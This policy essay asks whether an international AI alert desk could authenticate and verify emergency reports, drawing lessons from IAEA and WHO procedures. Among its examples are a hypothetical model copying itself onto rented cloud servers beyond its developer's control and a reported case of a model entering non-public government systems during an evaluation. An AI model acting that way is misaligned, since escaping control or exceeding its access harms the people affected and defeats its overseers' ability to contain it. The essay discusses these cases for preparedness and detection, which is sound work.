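# Can an international secretariat judge AI emergency alerts for itself?

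## What an alert desk has to decide and who can help it decide

Some international organizations keep an office that takes emergency messages from governments at any hour. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has one for nuclear accidents, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has one for disease outbreaks. Staff there receive a warning, judge how credible it is, and pass it to the countries that need it. An equivalent office for artificial intelligence (AI) would belong to a secretariat, the permanent staff of an international organization as distinct from its member governments. The part of the secretariat that receives warnings is its alert desk. An alert is any message warning the desk that an AI emergency may be under way or about to begin.

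The desk's first task is triage, which means deciding quickly which alerts need action, how urgently and by whom, before anyone has the full facts. For AI, other organisations usually hold those facts. The developer, the company that trains and runs the model, has the activity logs and the model itself. Some governments also have a national institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, that tests advanced models or investigates incidents. A desk in Geneva or Vienna would start with only the alert message and would have to phone these organisations to learn more.

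### What counts as an AI emergency

AI incidents are common, and most stay local. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study from a Beijing-based international body, defines an incident by its consequences, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or lost property. Here, "emergency" means a rarer case in which the possible harm is severe, it could cross borders, and people have only hours or days to limit it. A case can be an emergency before any harm has happened.

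That last condition matters because waiting for proof of harm can mean waiting too long. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for acting before anyone confirms harm: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. Its short list of events that meet this test includes stolen weights, loss of developer control and AI help with weapons of mass destruction. The chapters ahead use these three events and a large cyberattack as examples.

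The first is theft of a model's weights. Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until a model works. They are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can train it to stop refusing requests. The developer still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft for some time.

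The second is a model acting outside its developer's control. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine an unreleased model copying itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for it, and what legal power could force a shutdown.

In the third, AI agents run a large cyberattack, choosing targets and breaking in with little human direction, and hit hospitals or power grids in several countries at once. In the fourth, an AI gives a user practical help with making or spreading a pathogen as a biological weapon. The developer may have the whole conversation on file but not know what the user did next.

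Real events do not always fit one of these headings. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In the first hour, a duty officer in Canberra might not have known whether to call this a cyberattack, a loss of control or a botched test.

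### Four questions inside one alert

Suppose the desk receives a message in a government's name reporting that intruders have copied a leading model's weights. Someone has to establish whether that government sent it (authentication) and whether the theft happened (verification). Then someone has to judge the severity (how much harm the theft could do, how far it could spread and whether anyone can undo it) and decide whom to tell.

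Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. An honest official can send a genuine message that passes on a mistaken report. An employee who is afraid to sign a report may forge a message about a real theft. And a real theft may involve an old model whose weights anyone can already download.

They also require different knowledge. A duty officer can check a sender by calling a contact point, an office that each government names in advance to send and receive alerts at any hour. Proof of the theft is in the developer's logs. Severity depends on what the stolen model can do, which few people outside the developer and the institutes that tested it will know. Deciding whom to tell is partly political. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a writer with five years in emergency humanitarian response, treats this as an institutional question about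 who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency.

### Two ways to be wrong

The desk can raise a false alarm, or it can miss an emergency.

A false alarm wastes the money and attention of governments that act on it, and makes the next warning easier to ignore. A developer may also lose customers if someone orders a working service shut down. The harm could be much greater between rivals. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, so one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

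When an alert desk misses an emergency, responders lose hours they could have used to limit the harm. In a cyberattack, the delay may affect how many networks go down. If an AI model's weights are being stolen, those hours may be the only chance to prevent the loss, because nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it.

The desk should act on an alert when *p*, the probability that the emergency is real, is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). Here *F* is the harm done by acting on a false alert and *M* is the harm done by ignoring a real one. The rule assumes that acting in time prevents *M*. If *M* is 20 times *F*, the desk should act whenever *p* is above 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

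That is a low bar, and many false alerts would pass it. Suppose, hypothetically, that one alert in 100 is real, and that the desk recognizes nine in ten of the real ones but wrongly believes one in ten of the others. From 1,000 alerts, it would pass on 9 real emergencies and 99 false ones. A government receiving these warnings would find 11 out of every 12 to be wrong, and would probably stop reading them.

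The way out is for the desk to have several possible responses, because *F* depends on which one it uses. A quiet call to the developer does almost no harm if the alert is false, so the desk can make one on thin evidence. It needs a much higher probability that the alert is true before it tells every government that a rival's model is attacking power grids.

### Relay, broker or assessor

The three basic designs for an alert desk differ in how much of this judging the desk does itself. A relay forwards messages without judging them. A broker obtains judgements from outside experts and passes those on. An assessor judges with its own staff.

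If the stolen-weights alert arrives at two in the morning, the relay sends the text, unchanged, to every contact point within minutes. The strongest arguments for the relay are that it is fast, needs very few staff and requires little trust, since governments need not share secrets with it or accept its opinion. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations that predates the two governments' September 2026 agreement, argues for a dedicated line on similar grounds. It argues that American officials need to reach technically capable Chinese counterparts fast when weights are stolen or an AI system malfunctions, and that the existing hotlines fall short on speed, expertise, protocols and resilience.

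That argument assumes that there are experts at both the sending and receiving ends, but most countries could not supply them. The World Internet Conference compared 24 countries' readiness for advanced AI risks and found the poorer group especially weak in technical safety and evaluation, although that group had only three members. A government with those weaknesses would worry about an alert of stolen model weights that nobody had assessed, but would learn little from it.

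The broker would spend those first hours on the telephone, asking the developer what its logs show and two or three national institutes what the model can do. The argument for this design is that the expertise already exists, close to the models, and an international body would struggle to duplicate it. Just Security, an online law and policy forum, published a similar proposal for a standing rapid response network of the institutes in the United Kingdom, United States, European Union, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, with China included. The network would not need a treaty body, and its members would bind themselves to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses borders. But 48 hours is slow for a model that is copying itself, and the broker's answer would be limited by the institutes' access and candour, which vary.

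A secretariat acting as an assessor would have its own analysts examine the evidence and would issue a conclusion in its own name. The main advantage is independence. In the first hours, the people who know most about a stolen model are likely to be its developer and the developer's home government, and both have reasons to play the theft down. A neighbouring country may want an opinion from someone with no stake in the matter. An assessor that reads every alert could also notice that five minor reports from five countries share one cause, a pattern that Gomez and colleagues want assessed as a single case. But it would need scarce technical staff and access to evidence that developers guard closely, and it would face public blame for a wrong call.

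A desk can use more than one design in a single night. It could relay the bare notice in the first ten minutes, marked as unconfirmed, and then send a judgement from whoever is able to make one. The second message is harder to decide on, including whether the secretariat's own staff could write any of it.

### The duty to notify in nuclear safety and health

The IAEA's role rests on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in 1986, months after the Chernobyl disaster. A country that has joined the convention must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that may be physically affected if an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety. The notice covers what happened, when and where. The IAEA must then inform member states and relevant international organizations, and keep a focal point available around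 the clock.

Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, each country names a national focal point, which must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be a public health emergency of international concern. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, countries must report even a single case without weighing whether it might be such an emergency. WHO must keep its own contact points reachable at all times.

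Neither treaty was written with AI in mind, but each would cover some AI emergencies because of their effects. The health regulations apply to unusual disease events whatever their origin, so WHO would hear about an outbreak from a pathogen made with a chatbot's help as it would any other outbreak. But the regulations would not alert WHO to the chat log, which might have given weeks of warning, or to the theft of a model's weights.

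### Where AI incident reports go now

AI has its own reporting laws, all regional or domestic. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes incident reporting, which is formal notice to a designated authority, from the looser, voluntary sharing of information between developers and governments. Three laws establish formal incident reporting for developers of the most advanced models.

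| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if death or serious injury is imminent |
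| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An office within the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The European code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China (2025)*, which compares the code with Chinese plans, highlights the two-day limit for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and the five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The five-day limit covers stolen model weights. The limit is ten days for deaths and fifteen for other serious harms. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices, which requires reports to national market surveillance authorities within fifteen days at most.

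Most of these limits are very long for a desk that works in hours. Five days is ample time for a stolen model to spread beyond the reach of any court order. Gomez and colleagues point out that the European and Californian duties also mostly begin only after harm has occurred. The reports also stay within their home jurisdiction. SB 53 lets California pass them to its governor and legislature, to state agencies and to the federal government, but names no foreign or international recipient.

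### International channels in December 2026

No international body is publicly known to have both a mandate to receive AI emergency alerts and the staff to do it.

The nearest thing is a line between two governments. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly matching statements side by side. (The White House text has "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the AI channel as a direct way for either side to quickly notify the other of a serious incident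 involving its models. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen that week and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement does not settle who would receive alerts on the AI channel.

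Whatever its final shape, the channel has no secretariat in the middle and no place for a third country.

The United Nations has a scientific panel that assesses evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for discussing policy. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. The dialogue's first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggests that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents, and notes that an organization can adopt such protocols without waiting for a treaty. National institutes test models jointly through their own international network. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor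 that counts AI incidents from press coverage, so it can count them only after journalists have reported them.

The World AI Cooperation Organization's role is less clear. According to the World Internet Conference, twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, with purposes that include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI. The chair's statement from the AI conference held there at the same time called for early warning, emergency response and "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms". An alert desk would fit that call, but the statement provides neither a mandate nor the staff to run one around the clock.

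Governments are not equally prepared for the four example emergencies, either. Mengesha and colleagues rated how far governments could respond to different AI crises without special preparation, and found that existing institutions partly cover biological and cyber scenarios but not loss of control. The study was a small pilot that rated 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, so the result is only suggestive. It is still plausible, because health ministries and cybersecurity agencies have handled outbreaks and intrusions for decades, while nobody has comparable experience with a model that has copied itself to someone else's servers.

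Any new desk would also depend on governments having information to send and sending it routinely. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Six had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, and seven had them for notifying other countries of AI risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

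## Confirming who sent an alert and what it says

When a message reports stolen weights, the alert desk first has to find out who sent it and exactly what they are reporting. The IAEA makes the same two checks on reports of nuclear accidents, within set time limits. The steps and time limits are in the IAEA's *Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication* (2020), usually called the 2019 edition. Its time limits appear to be current, since the IAEA marks the previous edition, from 2012, as superseded but not this one.

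### How the IAEA handles a General Emergency message

A General Emergency is the most serious of the IAEA's emergency classes. It covers accidents at nuclear sites that require urgent action to protect people both on and off the site.

The country where the accident happens should notify the IAEA within two hours. A national official fills in a standard form and sends it, normally through a secure website called the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). The message goes to the Emergency Response Manager in Vienna, who can bring in on-call specialists under the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency System*.

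The IAEA aims to acknowledge the message within 15 minutes and to telephone the sender within 30. It uses the call to authenticate the message and to clarify it, which means confirming that the IAEA has understood it correctly. The manual calls clarification "verification", although this step does not test whether the event happened. The IAEA then publishes the message on USIE, where other governments' contact points, but not the public, can read it.

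The time limits also help the sender, because a country that has heard nothing after 15 minutes has reason to call. In an IAEA article about the manual, Kilian Smith, an IAEA response officer, gave examples of the questions it covers for governments, such as how long to wait for a reply and what to do next.

If everyone takes the full time allowed, the IAEA has a checked message after two and a half hours, and the country reporting the accident uses two of those hours. With an AI desk, most of the delay would probably also come from the party reporting. Shortening the call-back by ten minutes would achieve little if a developer had taken the full five days that the European code allows for reporting stolen weights.

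Despite its limits, the system can pass on information quickly. On 1 January 2024, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Ishikawa in Japan at 07:10 UTC. Just over an hour later, according to Energy Jobline, the Emergency Response Manager had a USIE message from Japan listing six nuclear power plants that the earthquake might have affected. At midday Japan posted an update that all its plants were operating normally, and other countries received it within seconds.

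### Why it takes minutes

Most of the work of confirming an alert happens long before the emergency. Governments name their contact points in advance and train the people who staff them. The IAEA shares the contact details only with governments and relevant international organizations, in an attachment to the manual. It says this is to keep the lines free for emergencies, but a private list also gives a forger less to imitate.

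To make the call-back, the duty officer dials the number on the list and ignores any number in the message, because a forger would supply their own. For this to work, each country needs a warning point, an office that answers at any hour and can reach someone with the authority to confirm what the country sent.

The standard form speeds up clarification. It has fields for the time, place and nature of the emergency and for the data that others need to judge the consequences of a radioactive release. The IAEA uses such forms to prevent ambiguity, and they matter most when a tired official is writing in a second language. A machine-readable format also lets receiving governments load the data without retyping it.

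### A genuine message can still be wrong

None of these steps establishes that the event is real, because the right office can still be mistaken.

The US Department of Energy (2026) saw this happen in a 2025 exercise at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. One contractor declared a General Emergency although the scenario did not meet the criteria for one, then downgraded it too early. Its notifications to outside organizations were neither prompt nor accurate. Calling the contractor back would have reached a real emergency team, but that team would have confirmed the incorrect classification.

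Authentication can raise the probability that an emergency is real, but only up to a limit. Let *q* be the probability that a message is genuine and *r* the probability that a genuine message is right about the event. If forged messages are always false, the probability that the emergency is real is *p* = *q* × *r*. Suppose *q* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.5, so *p* is 0.3. A successful call-back might raise *q* to 0.99, which raises *p* to just under 0.5. Further checks on the sender's identity cannot raise *p* above 0.5, because they don't change *r*, which depends on what the sender knows.

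The IAEA also learns of some events indirectly, so it has no sender to call. In 2024 it learned of 178 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological facilities or activities. National authorities reported some of them, and the IAEA learned of others from earthquake alerts or press reports.

### What an AI alert form would need

An AI desk could use a similar form, but with different fields, because the location of an accident matters far less for a copied file than for a reactor. For stolen weights, the desk would want to know which model and version the intruders took, where the developer had stored the files, when the copying happened and whether it has stopped. It would also want to know whether the sender has seen the logs or only heard about them.

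Clarifying an AI alert would probably be harder than clarifying one about a nuclear accident, because people use AI terms loosely. "The model escaped" could mean that it reached a second machine on the same test network, or that it is running on rented servers abroad. "They have the weights" could mean all of the weights or an encrypted fragment that nobody can use. The officer who calls to clarify has to know enough about AI to ask which meaning is intended.

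### Four kinds of sender

**Governments** are the easiest senders to register, but each has to decide which office speaks for it. An AI institute may be the first to hear of a runaway model, and a security agency the first to hear of a cyberattack. If every such office can send alerts, the desk may get two accounts of one event and not know which is official. A single national contact point avoids that but adds a step inside the country. It is probably better to give one office authority to confirm alerts and list one or two others as back-ups. The desk could also invite, but not require, reports of emergencies that do not affect another country, as the IAEA does.

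**Developers** of the most advanced models are few enough to register as well, but a government may not want its companies reporting directly to an international office. The desk could accept company alerts only through the home government, which is slower and lets that government withhold them. It could instead accept them directly and copy the government's contact point at the same time. The second arrangement is much better for emergencies that develop in hours, but governments would have to agree to it in advance.

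A call-back to a developer should reach a second person as well as the employee named on the message, because an intruder who controls that employee's account can answer questions sent to it. If the emergency is a model acting outside the company's control, the company's email and chat are suspect too, because an AI agent with access to them could send or delete an alert. The registered number should therefore belong to a phone that does not run through the company's systems.

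**Outside researchers** are too many to register. The desk could list the groups that test models regularly, but the person who finds a leaked model on a file-sharing site may be a student nobody there knows. An officer can look up the student's university independently and call its switchboard, or ask a national institute to vouch for the student, though neither may answer at a weekend. The sender's identity matters less here than it does for a government's alert, because a working link to the stolen files is equally useful whoever sends it.

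Alerts from **anonymous employees** are the hardest to confirm, because the normal check could expose the sender. If an officer phones the developer and reads the message aloud, a file name or meeting time may be enough to identify who wrote it. The officer can ask about the event without mentioning a report, for instance whether the company has seen unusual access to its weights that week, but the company may still wonder why the officer is asking that day.

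The desk has some ways to learn more without that call:

- It can run an anonymous mailbox. The employee writes through a website that keeps no record of where the message came from, receives a long random code, and uses the code later to read and answer questions. The code shows that the same person is writing again. The desk can then clarify the message, though it still cannot authenticate it.
- It can offer confidentiality in place of anonymity. The employee proves their identity to one trusted officer or an outside lawyer, who tells the desk only that the person works at the company. This is stronger evidence, but someone now holds a name that a court could demand or a hacker could steal.
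- It can accept a ring signature, a cryptographic method of proving that someone on a list signed a message without revealing who. This requires that the people on the list already have suitable keys. It also gives poor cover if only four people at the company knew about the theft.

Posting an alert unchanged, as a pure relay would, could also expose a whistleblower. Every government, including the one in the developer's home country, can read a restricted website like USIE. Staff would have to rewrite a whistleblower's alert before posting it and keep the original where few colleagues can open it.

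### When the phones and email are suspect

Call-back works only if the telephone network connects the call to the right agency. In a large cyberattack, the network may be down or the attackers may be diverting calls. They may also be reading the email of the agency trying to report the attack.

The simplest protection is a second channel that shares no equipment with the first, such as a satellite phone. Diplomats can also serve as a second channel. Most governments keep missions in Geneva or Vienna, so an official can carry a message across town if the mission has a safe way to hear from its capital. Governments could also agree code words with the desk in advance and keep them on paper, where a network intruder can't read them.

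Digital signature software uses the sender's secret key to compute a signature for each message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one letter of the message has changed. A valid signature shows that someone used the key, but that person may be an intruder at the official's computer. Keeping the key on a separate device that requires a PIN makes it harder for an intruder to use.

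A familiar voice is no longer strong evidence of who is speaking, since software can imitate one from a short recording. Images can mislead too. In its account of an exercise simulating an accident at Belgium's Tihange nuclear plant, the IAEA warned that manipulated images can disrupt an emergency response, and that AI can worsen misinformation as well as help to reduce it. The IAEA was concerned with what the public sees, but an alert desk would get such images as attachments.

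### How the checks fail

| Failure | Signs | What the desk can do |
|---|---|---|
| Forged message | The address is not on the list; the writer asks the desk not to call; the named office denies sending it | Warn the named office and anyone who has already seen the message |
| Intruder using a real account | The login is valid but the wording or form is unusual; the sender will not take a call | Reach a second person by another channel |
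| Outdated contact list | Email bounces; the number is dead; the named official left last year | Try the back-up contact, then the country's diplomatic mission |
| Message to the wrong office | No acknowledgement; a reply from someone who does not know the form | Phone the right office and stay on the line until it has the message |

These failures happen even in organizations that drill for emergencies. In the Savannah River exercise, the contractor that wrongly declared a General Emergency also failed to notify the federal manager it was supposed to go through to request a radiological assistance team. A wider Department of Energy review of three years of observations at US defence nuclear sites found recurring weaknesses in communication practices and notification equipment.

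The IAEA looks for such faults with ConvEx-1, the simplest of its three levels of exercise. The IAEA's *Preparing to Assist in a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency Under all Circumstances* (2020) explains that the exercise tests whether countries and international organizations can respond to an alert at any hour and within a set time, and whether their registered contact details are correct. The IAEA also measures how quickly the contact points respond.

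In 2024 only 42% of emergency contact points confirmed a test message, down from 51% in 2023, according to the IAEA's annual safety review. The tests covered USIE and other channels such as email and fax. The review calls them "communication tests" and doesn't explicitly link the figure to ConvEx-1. It also reports high participation in most ConvEx-1 and ConvEx-2 exercises, so the low figure doesn't mean that most countries ignore them.

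Some offices may have read the message and not bothered to confirm a test, but staff in Vienna can't tell that apart from a dead fax line. Nuclear contact points have had decades to get used to this routine, and a new list of AI contact points would be unlikely to do better in its first years.

Registering spare contacts would help. If each contact had a 42% chance of responding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one responded would be 66% with two contacts and 80% with three. The real gain would be smaller, because contacts in one country tend to share the same holidays and telephone network.

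Low response rates do the most damage when the desk is sending warnings out. They matter less when it calls back to confirm an alert, because staff who have just sent one are awake and expecting a call. If the alert is forged, staff at the office it names won't be expecting a call, and probably nobody will answer.

Suppose a message in a government's name reports at 3 a.m. that a model is copying itself across rented servers, and no one answers the registered number. Either the message is forged and the real office is closed for the night, or it is genuine and the listed number is out of date. It would be safer for the desk to keep trying the sender for a fixed time, perhaps the IAEA's 30 minutes, then mark the alert "sender unconfirmed" and pass it on for verification anyway. Waiting until morning would spare the desk some embarrassment if the message were forged, but it could use up the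 only hours in which anyone can stop the model. The desk can also ask the developer right away what it can see.

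## Finding out whether an unconfirmed report is true

Some reports have no official sender to call back. WHO deals with these every day, because it may hear of an outbreak from a local newspaper or a neighbouring country before the government concerned confirms it. Software gathers the reports, and analysts pick out the few that matter. WHO then asks the government whether the event is real, and the government has 24 hours to reply.

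### From four million items to 18 events

WHO's main tool for gathering reports is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system it developed with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. EIOS collects news articles, official web pages and other public text in many languages. It tags each item by disease and place and groups items that repeat one another, so analysts have much less to search through.

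WHO calls each item a raw signal, and its teams screened about 666,000 of them in the week of 15–21 June 2026, according to its *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026). Only 36 met the threshold for detailed assessment, which WHO calls categorization, and three of those repeated or updated others. Staff escalated 23 for operational attention and verified four new events that week. Most of the signals concerned familiar diseases such as measles and cholera, but the list also included a missing radioactive source, contaminated infant formula and a "not yet diagnosed disease".

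| Week in 2026 | Screened | Categorized | Escalated | New events verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–21 June | 666,000 | 36 | 23 | 4 |
| 22–28 June | 760,000 | 26 | 19 | 5 |
| 29 June–5 July | 672,000 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| 27 July–2 August | 654,954 | 29 | 19 | 3 |
| 10–16 August | 627,661 | 20 | 14 | 2 |
| 17–23 August | 604,275 | 31 | 21 | 2 |

Over these six weeks WHO screened almost four million items, categorized 156 (about one in 25,500), escalated 104 and verified 18 new events.

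The number of items screened is a poor guide to the number of signals found. WHO screened the most items and verified the most events in the week of 22–28 June. A week later, it categorized only 14 signals, although it screened slightly more items than in the mid-June week when it categorized 36. In the week of 17–23 August, it screened the fewest items of the six weeks but still categorized 31 signals. From late July to early August, it found 29 signals in a middling number of items.

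The last column isn't a success rate, because confirming an event can take longer than a week, and some of the events verified in one week probably began as signals in an earlier one. The signals that WHO escalated but had not verified weren't necessarily false, since some may have concerned outbreaks it already knew about.

Software has to do the first screening. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 666,000 items from the June week would need 1,850 hours, or the work of 46 people for 40 hours each. The 36 items that remained came to about five a day, which a few analysts can read properly. They can ask whether a dozen fevers in one district are unusual for the season, or whether two stories with different place names describe the same cluster. Software is less reliable at such questions, and a mistake could lead to an embarrassing request to a government about nothing.

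WHO now screens far more material than it did a few years ago. Esther Hamblion, then acting head of the WHO unit that does this work, reported in the training slides *IHR Operational Processes* that an average month involved 60,000 pieces of information scanned, 1,000 relevant signals and 35 new events. In the summer of 2026 WHO was screening about 2.8 million items a month and verifying about 13 new events. The older count may include events that governments reported themselves, so the fall from 35 to 13 may not be a real decline. But WHO screened about 47 times as much material without finding anything close to 47 times as many events.

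The published counts also leave out the worst kind of error, a real outbreak that the software or an analyst passed over.

### What a government must tell WHO

WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* define verification as a state giving WHO information that confirms the status of an event on its territory. Legally, then, WHO verifies an outbreak by getting an answer from the government, and it needs no laboratory or inspectors of its own. The weakness is that the same government stands to lose trade and tourism from the outbreak.

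The procedure runs through several articles:

- **Article 5** requires WHO to collect information on events through its own surveillance and assess whether they could spread internationally.
- **Article 9** lets WHO use reports from sources other than governments. Before acting on one, it must consult the state where the event is supposedly happening and try to obtain verification. Other states must also help. If they find infected travellers or contaminated goods from abroad, they should tell WHO within 24 hours as far as practicable.
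- **Article 10** requires WHO to request verification when an unofficial report describes a possible international emergency. The state has 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request, and the same 24 hours to provide whatever public health information is available.
- **Article 11** governs what WHO passes on to other countries, in confidence, so that they can respond.

The word "available" makes the duty easy to meet, because a government that has not yet tested any patients can comply fully by telling WHO that.

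WHO must also offer to help assess the event, which can include organizing support for an on-site investigation. If the state declines, WHO "should" under Article 10 share what it knows with other countries when the size of the risk justifies it, taking the state's views into account. The latest amendments changed "may" to "should". They took effect in September 2025 and apply to 182 of the 196 countries bound by the regulations, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* web page.

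This change is modest. The word "should" still leaves the decision to WHO, and the clause applies when a state refuses help, not when it misses the 24-hour limit. A government could accept the offer and then take two weeks to issue the visas without triggering the clause.

WHO has more freedom to share a press report than a government's own notification. Under Article 11, it generally can't circulate what a state has formally reported until one of several conditions is met, such as confirmed international spread or evidence that containment will probably fail. That restriction doesn't cover unofficial reports. This gives governments a reason to report early, since a state that notifies WHO keeps more influence over who hears next than one that waits for newspapers to report the event.

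WHO sends its confidential warnings through the Event Information Site, a restricted website for national contact points. The state concerned checks each entry for accuracy before WHO posts it. The public version, Disease Outbreak News, takes longer to clear. Hamblion estimated that 10 to 50 people are involved in producing and approving a notice.

### How promptly governments reply

In 2022, 66% of responses to verification requests across WHO arrived in 24 to 48 hours, according to Hamblion. This probably means that two-thirds came within two days.

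The 66% figure slightly overstates how often governments reply on time, because it counts only the requests that got a response. If governments had answered 80 requests out of 100, for example, and 66% of those answers were timely, WHO would have had timely answers to only 53 of its 100 requests. WHO's weekly figures for 2026 don't include reply times, so they don't show whether governments have become faster.

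The regulations set no penalty for a late reply. WHO relies mostly on persistence and on its existing staff and contacts. It sends requests through its regional contact points and its country offices, whose staff deal with the health ministry all year. A new AI secretariat would have no country offices, and it might have had no contact with a technology ministry before asking it about a disaster.

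### COVID-19 and Ebola, step by step

The start of COVID-19 and the 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo show that the same procedure can go wrong in very different ways. Bundibugyo virus is a less common relative of the Zaire ebolavirus, which has caused most Ebola epidemics.

| Step | COVID-19 | Bundibugyo virus |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | 31 December 2019 | 5 May 2026 |
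| Verification request | 1 January 2020 | No date in WHO's account |
| Confirmation | 3 January (the cluster); 9 January (a new coronavirus) | 15 May |
| WHO's public notice | 5 January | 16 May |

The scanning worked for COVID-19. On 31 December the health commission in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases, and WHO's office in China saw the statement. The same day, EIOS picked up a report of the cluster from ProMED, an online service that circulates outbreak news among specialists. WHO asked China to verify the report the next day. About two days later, on 3 January, China provided information on 44 patients with pneumonia of unknown cause.

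So WHO had verified the event within four days of the first signal, but it still knew very little about it. In its notice of 5 January, it passed on the Chinese investigators' preliminary view that there was no evidence of significant spread between people. China confirmed such spread on 20 January. The delay arose because WHO lacked information that people in China already had, not because expertise or laboratory capacity was missing. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, but the sequence became public only on 11 January. WHO had no power to obtain the information itself.

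The Bundibugyo outbreak was slow to confirm for a different reason. According to WHO's August account, the first tests after the 5 May alert came back negative because they were designed to detect Zaire ebolavirus. Confirmation took ten days because it required a broader test and sequencing at the national laboratory in Kinshasa, on the other side of the country. A prompt verification request would not have helped much, because the government could have replied within the hour, in good faith, that the patients had tested negative for Ebola.

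Scientists had known about Bundibugyo virus since 2007, so a lack of expertise was not the problem here either. The local laboratory had the wrong test, and nobody ordered the right one quickly enough.

The longest delay came before the alert. Genetic comparison of 139 virus samples suggests that the virus was circulating by early to mid-March, at least seven weeks before 5 May. WHO found the same weakness in both earlier outbreaks of the disease:

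- In Uganda in 2007, an investigation of a first alert in August was inconclusive. A second alert followed in November, after 20 deaths, and laboratory confirmation came 119 days after the first.
- In Isiro, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the earliest confirmed patient of the 2012 outbreak fell ill at least 35 days before anyone raised an alert. Laboratory confirmation then took 14 days.

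Confirmation has become much faster, but recognition hasn't. Early cases look like malaria, and the first unusual sign may be a few unexplained deaths or sick nurses. By 11 November 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 11,197 confirmed cases and 5,471 confirmed deaths, according to WHO's *Alert and response* (2026). Armed conflict and busy mining routes also helped the virus to spread, so nobody can say how many of those people an earlier alert would have saved. In October WHO (2026) set a goal that by 2030 every country should be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. That is extremely ambitious, given that doing so took seven weeks in Ituri, the province where this outbreak began.

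### Hantavirus on a cruise ship

Another outbreak in 2026 raised the question of which country to ask. Andes hantavirus, a South American rodent virus that can pass between people, infected passengers and crew on the cruise ship *Hondius*. By late June WHO had counted 12 confirmed cases, one probable case and three deaths. It had found no transmission since everyone left the ship and crews disinfected it.

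WHO's June account gives no dates for the first signal, the verification request, the laboratory confirmation or the first public notice, so it can't show whether problems with expertise, information or laboratories delayed the response. It does show that weeks later investigators still could not say where the infection began, even after comparing the first patient's travel route with the places where the virus is known to live.

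The people who might have been exposed had also scattered. Some had flown from Saint Helena and South Africa, others had left the ship in Tenerife, and health workers had to follow each of them for 42 days. A verification request goes to the state where an event is happening. If a ship has called at several ports, the request may have to go to several governments, each of which can confirm only its own part of the event.

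### Where an AI emergency would leave public traces

An AI desk could copy WHO's scanning quite cheaply by watching news of outages, security researchers' posts, file-sharing sites and the forums where criminals sell stolen data. How much it would find depends on the type of emergency.

A large cyberattack is the easiest kind of emergency to confirm. Hospitals cancel operations and power companies publish outage maps, so public evidence would arrive within hours and from several countries at once. The desk could not see from outside whether AI agents ran the attack, which is much harder to establish than the attack itself. That may not matter in the first hours, because hospitals need the same help either way.

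The theft of a model's weights may leave no public evidence. A thief might advertise the model to sell it or post it to embarrass the company, but a government that stole it would do neither. A model copying itself onto rented servers would leave traces mainly in cloud companies' records, as unexplained bills or complaints about abuse. An AI's help with a pathogen would become public only once people fell ill.

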